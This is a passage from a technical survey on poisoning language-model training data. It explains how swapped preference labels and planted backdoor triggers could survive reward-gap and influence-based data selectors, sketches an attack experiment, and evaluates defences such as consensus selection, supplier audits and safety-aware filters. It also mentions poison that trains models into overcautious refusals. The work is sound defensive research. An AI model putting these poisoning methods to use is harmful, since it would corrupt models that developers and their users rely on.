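It is less clear whether surrogates would work against LESS. Xia and colleagues found that data selected with Llama 2 7B was also good training data for other models. On a test of reading questions in nine languages, Mistral 7B scored 61.7 with that data, 60.3 with data selected with Mistral itself and 56.9 with random data. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, cites work in which small and large models gave highly correlated influence estimates, but warns that the agreement may not hold across architectures and training methods. Selection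 with two models can also yield different but equally useful examples, so these results don't show that poison adapted to one model would rank highly under the other.

An attacker also needs to know roughly what kind of score the developer uses. Ren and colleagues did not study fully private selectors, and the closest test is Bi-QSTO's transfer from DataMan to other quality raters.

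## Would filters for preference data keep poisoned comparisons?

An attacker can poison a preference pair just by swapping its chosen and rejected labels. The swap reverses the sign of the pair's reward gap, so if a selector ranks pairs by that gap, the attacker can move a pair from one end of the ranking to the other.

### Selecting pairs with small reward gaps

Qi and colleagues' selector scores pairs with two existing models, usually neither of them the one the developer will train. One has already been through preference training, and the other is the instruction-tuned model it started from. The gap is:

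gap = β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]

Here p is the probability that the preference-trained model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability that the earlier model gives to the same answer, and β is a constant the developer sets in DPO. The developer keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. In tests of several percentages on one dataset, keeping 10 to 15% worked best.

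Qi and colleagues tested the selector on four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs. They trained reward models on the selected 10% and measured how often these models preferred the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test. The selector beat random choice by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points, although training on all the data did better for three of the four datasets. For three datasets, the selector did worse than random choice on the reasoning questions.

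The argument for small gaps comes from the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(gap) = log(1 + e^−gap), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The rate at which the loss falls as the gap rises is:

weight = e^−gap / (1 + e^−gap) = σ(−gap)

The weight is 0.12 at a gap of 2, 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.88 at a gap of −2. A pair's gradient is this weight multiplied by the gradient of the gap, so a pair with a small gap tends to change the model more than one with a large gap.

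Qi and colleagues describe the weight as greatest when the gap is 0, but this holds only if no gap is negative, because the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the gap falls below 0. They base their argument on data without negative gaps, which they call undesirable because they suggest that someone has marked the wrong answer as chosen.

They also argue that small gaps mark the pairs the model is most uncertain about. The model's probability of preferring the chosen answer is σ(gap), so the entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the gap is 0, and falls to 0.37 at a gap of 2 or −2. Among pairs with negative gaps, uncertainty is therefore a reason to select those nearest zero, while the gradient weight is a reason to select the most negative. The published method ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it takes the most negative first.

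### What happens when an attacker swaps the labels

Suppose a pair consists of a clear, correct answer and a rambling, wrong one, and the scoring models give it a gap of 6. Almost any selector that looks for hard pairs would discard it. If an attacker swaps the labels, the gap becomes −6 and the pair moves to the front of the ranking. This is a direct deduction from the published rule, not an experimental result.

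In a hypothetical pool, the honest gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A selector that keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps would keep those below about −1.6. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its gap, so a swapped pair survives if its honest gap was above 1.6, as it is for nearly 40% of pairs. An attacker who swaps labels at random would get an enrichment of almost 4. An attacker who swaps only easy pairs could get all of them selected, for an enrichment of 10, the maximum possible when 10% of pairs are kept. In that case, if 1% of the pool were poisoned before selection, about 10% of the selected pairs would be poisoned.

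The attacker hardly needs a surrogate for this, because a person can recognise pairs in which one answer is plainly better just by reading them. A second person can recognise them too. Unlike clean-label poison, a swapped easy pair has a visibly wrong label, so a developer who pays two annotators to judge the same pair would probably notice the disagreement.

The rule would probably also keep pairs that were mislabelled by accident, and one of Qi and colleagues' results fits this. On SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit answers, a reward model trained on the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps scored 70.6% on RewardBench, compared with 68.8% for a random 10%. With only the lowest 5%, the score fell to 62.8%. The pairs with the very lowest gaps may have contained many wrong labels, though halving the amount of data could also explain some of the drop.

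Discarding every pair with a negative gap would also remove many honest comparisons, because reward models often disagree with honest people. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on SHP in *Best-of-Venom*, and it agreed with about 73% of held-out human choices. If Qi and colleagues' scoring models disagreed with the SHP labels as often, about 27% of the pairs would have negative gaps. The scoring models would then contradict the label of every pair in the lowest 10%. Since the selector still beat random choice on SHP, many of those labels were presumably right.

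### Would the absolute gap or a floor at zero help?

A developer could rank pairs by the absolute size of the gap, which matches the argument from uncertainty. Swapping a label would then leave the pair's score unchanged. A developer could also set a floor at zero, discarding all negative gaps and keeping the smallest of the rest. The table shows what each rule would do with four kinds of swapped pair:

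| Honest gap → gap after the swap | Lowest signed gap | Smallest absolute gap | Floor at zero | Widest positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → −6 | Kept first | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded |
| 0.1 → −0.1 | Depends on the other pairs | Kept | Discarded | Discarded |
| −0.1 → 0.1 | Depends on the other pairs | Kept | Kept | Discarded |
| −6 → 6 | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded | Kept first |

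If the filter uses the absolute gap, an attacker would have to swap labels on close calls. These swaps are harder for a human to catch, since reasonable annotators disagree about such pairs, but each one probably affects the model less. Swapping the label also doesn't make a pair more likely to pass the filter, because an honest pair with the same two answers would have been kept too.

A floor at zero limits the attacker to pairs on which the scoring model slightly disagrees with the honest label, and the attacker needs a good surrogate to find these reliably. The floor also removes the honest pairs that the scoring model gets wrong, which may be the most useful for training. A developer who suspects poisoning might accept that loss or send those pairs back to a trusted annotator.

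### Selecting pairs with wide margins

Other researchers recommend the opposite rule, keeping pairs in which the chosen answer is much better than the rejected one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They took answers from seven points in the range of scores and trained models on the 21 possible pairings.

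For one Llama 3 model, the best combination paired an answer two standard deviations above the average with one two standard deviations below. The model won 48.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after a correction for answer length. It won 34.6% when the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the average. Pairing the very best answer with the very worst gave a win rate about three points below the best result. It also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting.

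Some theory also supports this side. In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO has a better guarantee on its speed of convergence when trained on more pairs with wide margins, provided that the reward and the model's own probabilities rank the two answers in the same order. The result concerns training speed under simplifying assumptions, so it doesn't show that the trained model gives better answers.

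The two sides may be measuring different things. Xiao and colleagues built new pairs and measured the margin with a separate reward model, while Qi and colleagues chose among existing pairs and measured it with a DPO-trained model. *Less is More* (2025) reports that these two kinds of margin are only weakly correlated, so a pair can have a wide margin by one measure and a narrow one by the other.

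A rule that favours wide margins would discard most swapped easy pairs, but an attacker could get past it in two ways. The first is to swap labels where the scoring model is confidently wrong. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, for example, the attacker could look for pairs in which people rightly preferred the short answer and swap those labels. The second is to write an excellent answer that contains the payload and pair it with a poor one, so that the label is arguably correct and the margin is wide.

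Baumgärtner and colleagues' data gives some idea of how well the second approach might work. They wanted a model to mention a particular company or organisation in a positive or negative tone, and had a language model write answers that did so. They built three kinds of poisoned pair, and checked how often a reward model trained only on clean data agreed with the poisoned label. They did this for SHP and for HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements of chatbot answers:

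| Answer marked as chosen | Answer marked as rejected | Agreement, SHP | Agreement, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer | Answer that people rejected | 80% | 58% |
| Planted answer | Same subject in the opposite tone | 49% | 50% |
| Answer that people rejected | Same subject in the opposite tone | 20% | 42% |
| Ordinary clean pair | – | 73% | 72% |

On SHP, the clean reward model agreed with the first kind of poison more often than with honest human labels. The planted answers came from a language model and were paired with Reddit comments, so they may simply have been better written. A selector that keeps wide margins might well keep these pairs. The reward model disagreed with the labels on 80% of the pairs in the third row, so a selector that keeps the lowest signed gaps might select those instead. An attacker who submitted all three kinds might therefore get some poison past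 either selector. However, these percentages show only the sign of each margin, and a selector also uses its size.

Combining several margins should make the attacker's task harder. *Less is More* describes a selector that lowers a pair's score if any one of its scoring models gives the pair a low margin. A swapped easy pair would score poorly, because all the models would rate the wrong answer, which is labeled as chosen, below the right one.

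Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, instead score a pair by how far the model's current margin falls short of a reward model's margin. This favours pairs with a clearly better answer that the model hasn't yet learned to prefer. If the margins keep their signs, easy pairs with swapped labels should again score badly. A polished answer with an unusual payload might score very well, since a reward model could rate it highly while the model being trained still gives it a low probability.

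### Preference poisoning without a selector

In nearly all the research on preference poisoning, researchers put the poison directly into the training set. The attackers differ mainly in what they control. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), a malicious annotator writes prompts and judges the answers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) limits the annotator to swapping labels, in an attack called RankPoison. The attacker in Baumgärtner and colleagues' work adds new pairs to a public dataset.

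More recent studies focus on DPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, choose pairs by their DPO reward gap and swap the labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines what an ordinary user can achieve by rating a chatbot's answers. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attack models that answer questions about images while leaving every label correct.

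| Attack | What the attacker does | Share of preference data poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Adds a trigger to harmful prompts and prefers the harmful answer | About 5% | The backdoor survives the whole of training |
| Wang and colleagues | Swaps labels to favour long answers | 5% | 73% of answers are longer than a clean model's, against 57% for random swaps |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds pairs that favour a subject in a chosen tone | 1–5% | The reward model prefers planted answers to the original good ones 80–95% of the time |
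| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Adds a trigger and swaps labels on easy pairs | 0.5% | About as harmful as 4–5% random poison, by one measure |
| *LLM Hypnosis* | Rates answers as an ordinary user | 10% | Planted content affects 11% of multiple-choice and 5% of open-ended answers |
| Jian and Yang | Makes invisible changes to images | 2% | Up to 98% attack success |

The first three rows are now mostly of historical interest because the researchers used models such as Llama 2 and FLAN-T5 and trained a separate reward model first. The rates also depend on what counts as success. Rando and Tramèr needed only 0.5% poison to corrupt the reward model, reducing its accuracy at spotting harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. They needed about ten times as much to carry the backdoor through the reinforcement learning stage.

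Results on DPO vary just as widely. Wu and colleagues' BenchDoor attack on DPO, which used a training procedure adapted from the benchmark PoisonBench, had only limited success even with 10% poison. *SAFER* (2025), however, cites earlier work in which swapping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model. These attacks had different payloads, so the figures don't establish a single dangerous poisoning rate for preference data.

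Pathmanathan and colleagues' figure of 0.5% also needs some qualification. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model's answers at 3.42 out of 5 when chosen poison made up 0.5% of the data. With random poison, the rating was 3.43 at 4% and 2.93 at 5%. But their second judge, a clean reward model, scored the 0.5% attack at 2.46, compared with 3.02 and 4.26 for the random ones. After two passes, the chosen poison was barely more harmful than the same amount of random poison. Without a trigger, even well-chosen poison had to make up about 25% of the data for the attack to work.

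### Why swapping easy pairs is so effective

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyze label swaps in a simplified model. The logarithm of an answer's probability in this model depends linearly on a list of features, apart from a term shared by all answers to the prompt. Swapping a pair's label then changes the total gradient by the same amount at any point in training.

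The weights given earlier show why. An honest pair with a gap of 2 pushes the model towards the better answer with a weight of 0.12. After the swap, it pushes towards the worse answer with a weight of 0.88, a total change of 1. For a pair with a gap of 0, the total change is also 1 (0.5 + 0.5).

The change in the gradient is therefore β times the difference between the two answers' features. If no answer's features have a length greater than 1, that difference has a length of at most 2. To make a chosen target model the outcome of training, the attacker must cancel the gradient that the clean data would produce at that target, which requires:

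number of swaps ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

Here ‖g‖ is the length of that gradient. This is only the minimum number of swaps, and the attacker may need many more if the available pairs don't point in useful directions.

In the same simplified model, swapping easy pairs can be more useful than swapping hard ones, even though every swap has a total weight of 1. A pair's gap is large when the difference between its answers points in the direction that clean training moved the model, so swapping the easiest pairs pushes the model back towards where it started. This could explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues' choice of pairs worked so well, although real language models are far from linear.

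Adding new pairs may be less efficient than swapping existing ones. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed how many pairs an attacker must add to reach a chosen target. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, that number grows in proportion to the original dataset. This attack differs from the backdoors that needed a nearly constant number of documents, probably because the attacker here has to outweigh clean data that teaches the opposite.

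Nika and colleagues also found that DPO tends to stay closer to its starting model under attack than the older method does, especially when the attacker's target is far away. Pathmanathan and colleagues, in contrast, found DPO more vulnerable. They compared particular attacks on language models, while Nika and colleagues analysed an attacker who knows the training problem fully and can create pairs with any features.

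### Attacks that already use a selector's score

Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacker and Qi and colleagues' selector rank pairs by essentially the same gap. The attacker trains a DPO model on clean data, computes every pair's gap, and swaps the labels of the pairs with the largest gaps. A selector with similar scoring models would give these swapped pairs the lowest gaps in the pool and select them first. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 212 of the dataset's 42,537 pairs would be poisoned. If a developer kept 10% of the data and all 212 survived, they would make up about 5% of the selected pairs. Random selection would keep about 21 of them.

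Rando and Tramèr tried the same kind of choice with a separate reward model, poisoning the pairs with the widest margins, and it worked about as well as choosing at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the older method's two training stages make it more resistant to carefully chosen poison. If a selector filtered the data, the choice of pairs could matter a lot even for this attack, because it would determine how many poisoned pairs reached training.

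RankPoison poisons different pairs, which would suit a different selector. It first keeps the quarter of the data for which swapping the label changes the reward model's loss the least. The loss changes by exactly the size of the reward gap, so with a gap of 2, for instance, it rises from 0.13 to 2.13. This step therefore selects pairs with gaps near zero. Among those, RankPoison swaps the labels of the pairs in which the rejected answer is longest compared with the chosen one.

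A selector based on the absolute gap would probably keep much of this poison, but one based on the signed gap might discard most of it if enough honest pairs had clearly negative gaps. Wang and colleagues chose near-ties to avoid damaging the model's safety training, and this seems to have worked. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random swaps.

DPOison-VL chooses poison using a score close to an influence score. It multiplies each poisoned pair's gradient by the gradient of the behaviour the attacker wants, much as LESS does with its target examples, and keeps the pairs with the highest results. There is no particular reason a reward-gap selector would keep or discard these pairs. Since the labels are correct, the attacker could start from unpoisoned pairs that the selector already ranks well and then alter the images. The alterations might change the reward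 gaps, but the attacker could check this with a copy of the scoring models.

It is unclear how well these attacks would transfer to a developer's private scoring models. Qi and colleagues got similar results with scoring models from three families and take this as a sign that models rank pairs consistently. *Less is More* found a strong correlation between gaps from two Llama models of different sizes. But Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by only 22%, and that Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either.

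That low overlap is less of an obstacle than it seems, because with a 10% budget a swapped pair only has to fall below a much looser cutoff than the one for the developer's 212 easiest pairs. A pair that is extremely easy for one model is likely to be at least fairly easy for another.

When the pairs are scored could matter more than which model scores them. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested filters on a Mistral model with 5% poison. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, while removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poison chosen by reward gap. This looks like the opposite of what the label-swap argument predicts. The model used to compute the loss had probably already trained on the poisoned pairs and learned the trigger, so those pairs had low loss.

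The two studies of uncertainty-based selection on images differed in timing in the same way. Qi and colleagues' scoring models are usually finished before the developer collects the pool, so they should still rate swapped pairs as hard. If the developer instead used a model trained on the pool, a small-gap selector might discard the same backdoor. Poison without a trigger would be harder to catch this way, because the clean pairs would keep training the model against the swapped labels.

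### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a test of poisoned preference data written to be kept by a selector based on difficulty or uncertainty. The experiment would take little compute. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, Qi and colleagues computed the gaps, selected 10% of the pairs and trained a model in 83 minutes. The first step would be to score a poisoned dataset and count how many poisoned pairs each selector keeps, which needs no training.

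A convincing version would include the following:

1. Poison 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of a public preference dataset in four ways: random swaps, swaps of easy pairs, swaps of near-ties, and correctly labelled pairs whose chosen answer contains the payload. Make each with and without a trigger.
2. Select 10% of the pairs by signed gap, absolute gap, smallest gap above zero, widest margin and random choice. Score the pairs with the attacker's own models, with models from another family, and with a model already trained on the pool.
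3. Train several models on each selection and on the full dataset, and compare them with models trained on clean data selected in the same way.
4. Repeat the training with the same number of poisoned pairs but a different amount of clean data, to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share.

If the deduction about label swaps is right, nearly all the swapped easy pairs should survive selection by signed gap, and few should survive the other rules unless the scoring model has made a mistake. The harm they would do is harder to predict. A backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned pairs might be no stronger than without a selector, though it should be much stronger than after random selection.

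For a payload without a trigger, the result would depend on what the selector does to the honest pairs. A small-gap selector discards the easy pairs, which most clearly train the model to prefer good answers and would otherwise counteract the swapped pairs. An attacker who controls 1% of the pool might then do noticeable damage, even though Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 25% when the model trained on the whole pool.

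## Can selection be made robust to suppliers who adapt?

The selectors that Ren and colleagues tested failed on different payloads, so a developer could train only on examples that two quite different selectors both rank highly. Ren and colleagues built a defence on this idea, CONCERT (Consensus-Certified Selection), which also includes an audit for suppliers with suspiciously many examples in the selected data. Neither part requires the developer to know anything about the payload.

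### Auditing the suppliers

The audit needs a record of who supplied each example, which many developers already keep for licensing reasons. It compares the number of a supplier's examples that the selector kept with the number that random selection would produce. If the pool has N examples, n of them from this supplier, and the developer keeps k, the number of the supplier's examples in a random selection follows the *hypergeometric distribution*:

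probability of exactly x = C(n, x) × C(N − n, k − x) / C(N, k)

Suppose a supplier provides 4 of 20 examples and the developer keeps 5, including 3 from this supplier. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 examples from 20. Of these, 480 include exactly three of the supplier's examples and 16 include all four, so the probability that a random choice would include three or more is 496 / 15,504, or 3.2%. This probability is the supplier's *p-value*.

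A developer with 100 honest suppliers would get about five p-values below 5% by chance, so Ren and colleagues correct for the number of suppliers in two ways. Holm's method keeps the chance of at least one false alarm below 5%. With six suppliers, it flags nobody unless the lowest p-value is below 0.8%, so a p-value of 3.2% would not raise an alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and is meant to keep the average share of false alarms among the flagged suppliers below 5%.

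The audit works very well when one supplier provides all the poison. DEITA selected about 269 of the 500 false facts, whereas random selection would pick about 75, give or take 8.

The audit can also flag an honest supplier of good data. For example, a supplier might provide 10,000 of a pool's 100,000 examples, and the selector might keep 16.5% of them, compared with 15% of the whole pool. That is 150 more examples than random selection would keep on average, a difference of more than four standard deviations, so the audit would flag the supplier even though its data is only slightly better than average. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to review the data, not as proof of malice.

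They also checked the false-alarm rate by shuffling the examples 1,000 times among suppliers of equal size. Holm's method flagged at least one supplier in 2.9 to 5.1% of these simulations. This confirms that the statistics work, but shuffling removes any real differences in quality between suppliers, so it doesn't show how often the audit would flag honest suppliers in practice.

An attacker can weaken the audit by spreading the poison across several accounts. With six suppliers, the detection rate was 48% for the false facts and 34% for the insecure code using the Benjamini–Hochberg method, and 28.5% and 17% using Holm's method.

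Splitting the poison across accounts helps mainly if each account also sends clean data. In the code experiment, DEITA kept all the poison but only 9% of the clean examples. If an account sent only 15 poisoned examples, DEITA would keep all 15, which random selection would do less than once in a trillion times. If the account also sent 235 clean examples, DEITA would keep about 22 of those, for a total of 37 out of 250, almost exactly the number expected from random selection.

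### Using the worse of two ranks

The second part of CONCERT replaces the selection rule and needs no information about suppliers:

1. Rank the pool with the selector already in use.
2. Rank it with several other selectors, and choose as a partner the one whose ranking correlates least with the first.
3. Give each example the worse of its two ranks.
4. Keep the examples that do best on this measure until the budget is full.

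Suppose a pool has five examples and the developer keeps two. Example A is poison that an attacker wrote to suit the first selector:

| Example | First selector's rank | Partner's rank | Average rank | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (poison) | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first selector alone would keep A and B. Averaging the ranks would keep the same two, because A's first place makes up for its fourth. Using the worse rank would keep B and C. In the experiment with insecure code, averaging let through 7 of the 93 poisoned examples, while the worse-rank rule let through none.

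### What the guarantee covers

CONCERT guarantees that every example it keeps ranks above a cutoff on both selectors, which is third place in the small example. The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker wrote the poison, but the kept examples may still be harmful. If A had come second on both lists, CONCERT would have kept it.

The cutoff on each ranking is also looser than the budget. If two rankings are unrelated, the share of the pool in the top fraction t of both is t². Filling a budget of 15% requires t² = 0.15, so t is about 0.39, and an example only needs to be in the top 39% or so of each ranking.

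The choice of partner therefore matters a lot. Suppose the poison is always at the top of the first ranking but is spread evenly through the partner's. About 39% of it would survive, for an enrichment of 0.39 / 0.15, or 2.6. That is well below 6.67, but the poison would still be more concentrated than in the original pool. Adding a third unrelated selector would lower the enrichment only to 1.9. For CONCERT to dilute the poison, the partner has to rank most of it low, and a low correlation across the whole pool doesn't ensure that.

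In the experiments, the partners ranked the poison poorly. For false facts, the rule picked AlpaGasus over IFD and LESS. AlpaGasus already diluted false facts when used alone, while IFD concentrated them more than threefold and would have been a riskier partner. For insecure code, the only candidate was IFD, which had kept none of that poison. Ren and colleagues report that an arbitrary partner doesn't make selection safe.

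Combining two selectors that measure similar things would probably add little protection over using one, because the poison that Li and colleagues wrote to suit DataMan also survived well under QuRater and DEITA.

### How well CONCERT worked

Ren and colleagues tested CONCERT with DEITA as the first selector and a budget of 15%:

| | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | AlpaGasus | IFD |
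| Enrichment with DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| Enrichment with CONCERT | 0.67 | 0 |
| Effect on the trained model | Loss of truthfulness 75% smaller | 0 of 90 outputs insecure, down from 41–56 |
| DEITA's clean choices that CONCERT kept | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| DEITA's clean choices that the partner alone kept | 51.4% | 60.1% |

The last two rows show why a developer might prefer CONCERT to switching selectors. AlpaGasus alone would also have kept out most of the false facts, but it would have discarded nearly half of the clean examples that DEITA chose.

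The evidence is stronger for the code than for the false facts. None of the three models trained with the defence wrote insecure code in the test, and their programming scores hardly changed. However, as with the attack, Ren and colleagues had trained these models on selections from an earlier version of the pool. The 75% figure for false facts comes from a single training run of each kind.

An enrichment of 0.67 also means that about 50 of the 500 false facts survived, making up 6% of the training data. That may be tolerable for a payload that depends on its share of the data, but less so for a backdoor, which may not need many more than 50 examples. Ren and colleagues didn't test CONCERT on backdoors or refusals.

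Most of the extra computation comes from running the partner. Scoring 5,500 examples on an H100 graphics processor took 0.97 hours with AlpaGasus and 0.07 hours with DEITA. At AlpaGasus's rate, a pool of a million examples would take about 176 hours of processor time. Trying several candidate partners would add a scoring pass for each one.

### An attacker who knows the rule

Anyone with copies of CONCERT's selectors can work out which partner the developer will choose, so the method doesn't depend on secrecy. Ren and colleagues tested an attacker who worked this out, wrote up to 32 versions of each poisoned example, and submitted the one that did best under CONCERT's own rule.

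This didn't help the attacker with insecure code, and CONCERT still selected none of it. With false facts, the attacker raised enrichment under CONCERT from 0.44 to 0.56, but in a different pool where the original attack was weaker. Enrichment under DEITA alone was 1.64 on that pool.

The attacker could only choose among versions from a generator that wasn't optimized to satisfy both selectors. If IFD ranks every version of an insecure program poorly, choosing the best of 32 helps very little, just as writing more refusals helped little against DEITA. A more determined attacker would rewrite the examples repeatedly, using both selectors' scores as feedback. Ren and colleagues say they didn't test this. It is the most important missing experiment, because Bi-QSTO used a similar process to combine a high quality rating with a harmful gradient.

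CONCERT's test is also narrower than the cumulative-entropy coreset's, which covered five kinds of adaptive attacker. CONCERT has so far worked against attackers who search harder through the same kind of text, but nobody knows how it would perform against new text written for both selectors.

### Removing examples when several rankings agree

The removal filter for captioned images in *TraceGuard* also combines rankings, but it looks for examples that appear suspicious in several of them, whereas CONCERT drops an example if either selector ranks it poorly.

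TraceGuard uses public image and text models to take six measurements of each image and its caption. One checks whether similar images have similar captions. Another counts how often a phrase in the caption appears elsewhere in the dataset, and a third checks whether deleting a phrase makes the caption more like those of similar images. The filter turns the measurements into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the most suspicious 10%. It then looks for a cutoff that separates the examples with high counts from the rest, so the developer doesn't have to guess how much data is poisoned.

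The method assumes that a small amount of poison must repeat some pattern to change the model, and that the repetition leaves traces even if each example looks normal. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. When models were trained on the remaining data, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

TraceGuard has a high average but still fails in some cases. It removed 91% of the poison from one attack, yet the attack's success rate after training was 94%, about the same as without the filter. Removing all the poison lowered the rate to 1.6%. TraceGuard also removed 5 to 10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of the data in a mixture of them, so a developer can't take a removal as evidence of an attack.

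As with CONCERT, averaging the rankings worked worse. When the researchers averaged each example's ranks on the six measurements and removed the same number of examples, the attack success rate ranged from 24% to 100% across the five cases they tested. An attack may stand out on only one or two measurements, and averaging those with the others hides it.

TraceGuard's test was harder than CONCERT's because the adaptive attackers it was tested against could redesign the poison, and they sometimes got past the filter. TraceGuard also misses poison when the poisoning rate is low. Its measurements compare images with text, so it would need substantial changes to work on instruction data.

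### Influence that stays the same when the meaning changes

High influence alone is a poor sign of poison because useful examples have it too. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) instead examines how an example's influence changes when the meaning of the test inputs is reversed.

For instance, a clean training review labelled positive should make a model more likely to call "I enjoyed this film" positive. If the test sentence becomes "I did not enjoy this film", that push becomes unhelpful, so the influence should change sign. A backdoor example teaches the model to associate a trigger with the positive label whatever the rest of the sentence means, so its influence should stay strong and keep the same sign.

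The first version reversed the inputs in only one way and worked badly. It flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, or 3.5%. Li then used six transformations of three kinds, including swapping words for their opposites and rephrasing sentences as negative questions. On a sentiment dataset of 1,000 examples, 3.3% of them poisoned, the results were:

| Method | Poison found | Flagged examples that were poisoned |
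|---|---|---|
| Influence varies most across the six transformations | 100% | 66% |
| Suspicious under several kinds of transformation | 91% | 100% |

These results are promising but need some caution. The first method looks for influence that varies, which is hard to reconcile with the original idea that a poisoned example's influence stays the same. The paper also reports 95.0% overall accuracy for the second method, but detecting 91% of the poison with no false alarms would give 99.7%.

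On maths problems, where 1% of the data was poisoned, only 15 of the 100 most suspicious examples contained poison. Removing all 100 still eliminated the backdoor without reducing accuracy. Li also filtered the sentiment data by loss alone and found no poison among the 1,000 examples with the highest loss, which fits with models tending to learn backdoors quickly.

The method assumes that the developer can reverse a test input's meaning and knows how the correct answer should change. This is easy for film reviews and much harder for a request to write a poem or a program. The test inputs also have to reveal the backdoor. In the first experiment, Li chose 100 test inputs that contained many of the attacker's trigger words, which a real developer wouldn't know.

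Li's attacks weren't designed to evade the detector, and the models had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Computing the scores for 1,000 examples took up to four hours on one A100 processor, even with a very small model. For now, the detector looks more useful for investigating a suspicious dataset than for screening a large pool.

### Selectors trained to preserve safety

Some selectors compare the pool with a small or medium-sized dataset that the developer already trusts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, train a selector to choose data that leaves a model good at predicting trusted, safe answers. This involves two nested problems:

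choose weights w to minimise: loss of θ(w) on the trusted data

where θ(w) is the model that minimises: weighted loss on the pool

To solve this approximately, the full method trains two copies of a model, one on the weighted pool alone and the other on the pool plus the trusted data. If an example has a loss of 1.2 under the first copy and 2.0 under the second, learning the safe answers has made it harder to fit. The method treats this as a sign of conflict and lowers the example's weight. At the end, the developer keeps the examples with the highest weights.

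The main experiments used a version that needs less compute. It has only the second copy and lowers each example's weight in proportion to its loss. This is nearly the reverse of a difficulty-based selector, since it favours examples that a safety-trained model predicts easily. Poison written to look difficult would probably do badly. But safety-trained models predict refusals easily, so poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless requests might do well. Shen and colleagues didn't test this payload.

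Their pool contained 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. The table shows how much more often GPT-4 preferred the resulting 7-billion-parameter model's answers than it would if that model were no better than one trained on the whole pool, in percentage points. The ranges cover two different models used to train the selector:

| Training data | Gain on safety tests | Gain on ordinary requests |
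|---|---|---|
| SEAL's best 80% | 15.7–19.1 | 4.8–5.8 |
| Random 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL's best 20% | 14.2–14.5 | 3.3–4.7 |
| Random 20% | 15.2 | 2.9 |

SEAL was clearly better than random selection when the developer kept most of the data. When the developer kept only 20%, random selection did slightly better on safety, probably because training on less data changes an already safe model less. SEAL therefore helps mainly by letting a developer keep more data. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, about as long as training the model on the whole pool.

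Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, describe a cheaper method called LARF. They first find the layer of the model that most affects refusals, by making each layer's parameters slightly larger or smaller and counting how many requests the model refuses. They then compute the average representation at that layer for harmful requests with harmful answers, and again for the same requests with refusals. Each example's score is:

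score = similarity to the harmful answers − similarity to the refusals

A high score marks an example for removal. LARF processed the Alpaca dataset in half an hour on one processor, while SEAL took six hours on eight.

LARF is good at finding ordinary examples that weaken safety. Llama 3.1 complied with 39% of harmful requests in one test after training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF scored highest, compared with 18.5% after training on random examples. Removing such examples from larger datasets had a smaller effect. Using LARF to remove 2,000 of 10,000 examples reduced the rate of the most harmful answers by four to six percentage points in four of nine combinations of model and dataset, and by less than one point in the other five. In the same experiments, SEAL sometimes did worse than random removal.

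*Follow the Gradient* uses gradients for a similar purpose on a much larger scale. It scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 processors by computing gradients for only the last four blocks of the model. Removing the 20% of examples whose gradients were most like those of unsafe answers reduced the success of an automated jailbreak method by up to 22%, more than filtering with a language-model judge did. The trained models mostly kept their abilities.

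These methods rely on the developer having trustworthy reference data and knowing what kind of harm to look for. So does *DataShield*, which measures how much an example encourages compliance with harmful requests. None of these methods directly checks for false facts or overcautious refusals. LARF would probably rate poisoned refusals as especially safe, because it rewards similarity to refusals.

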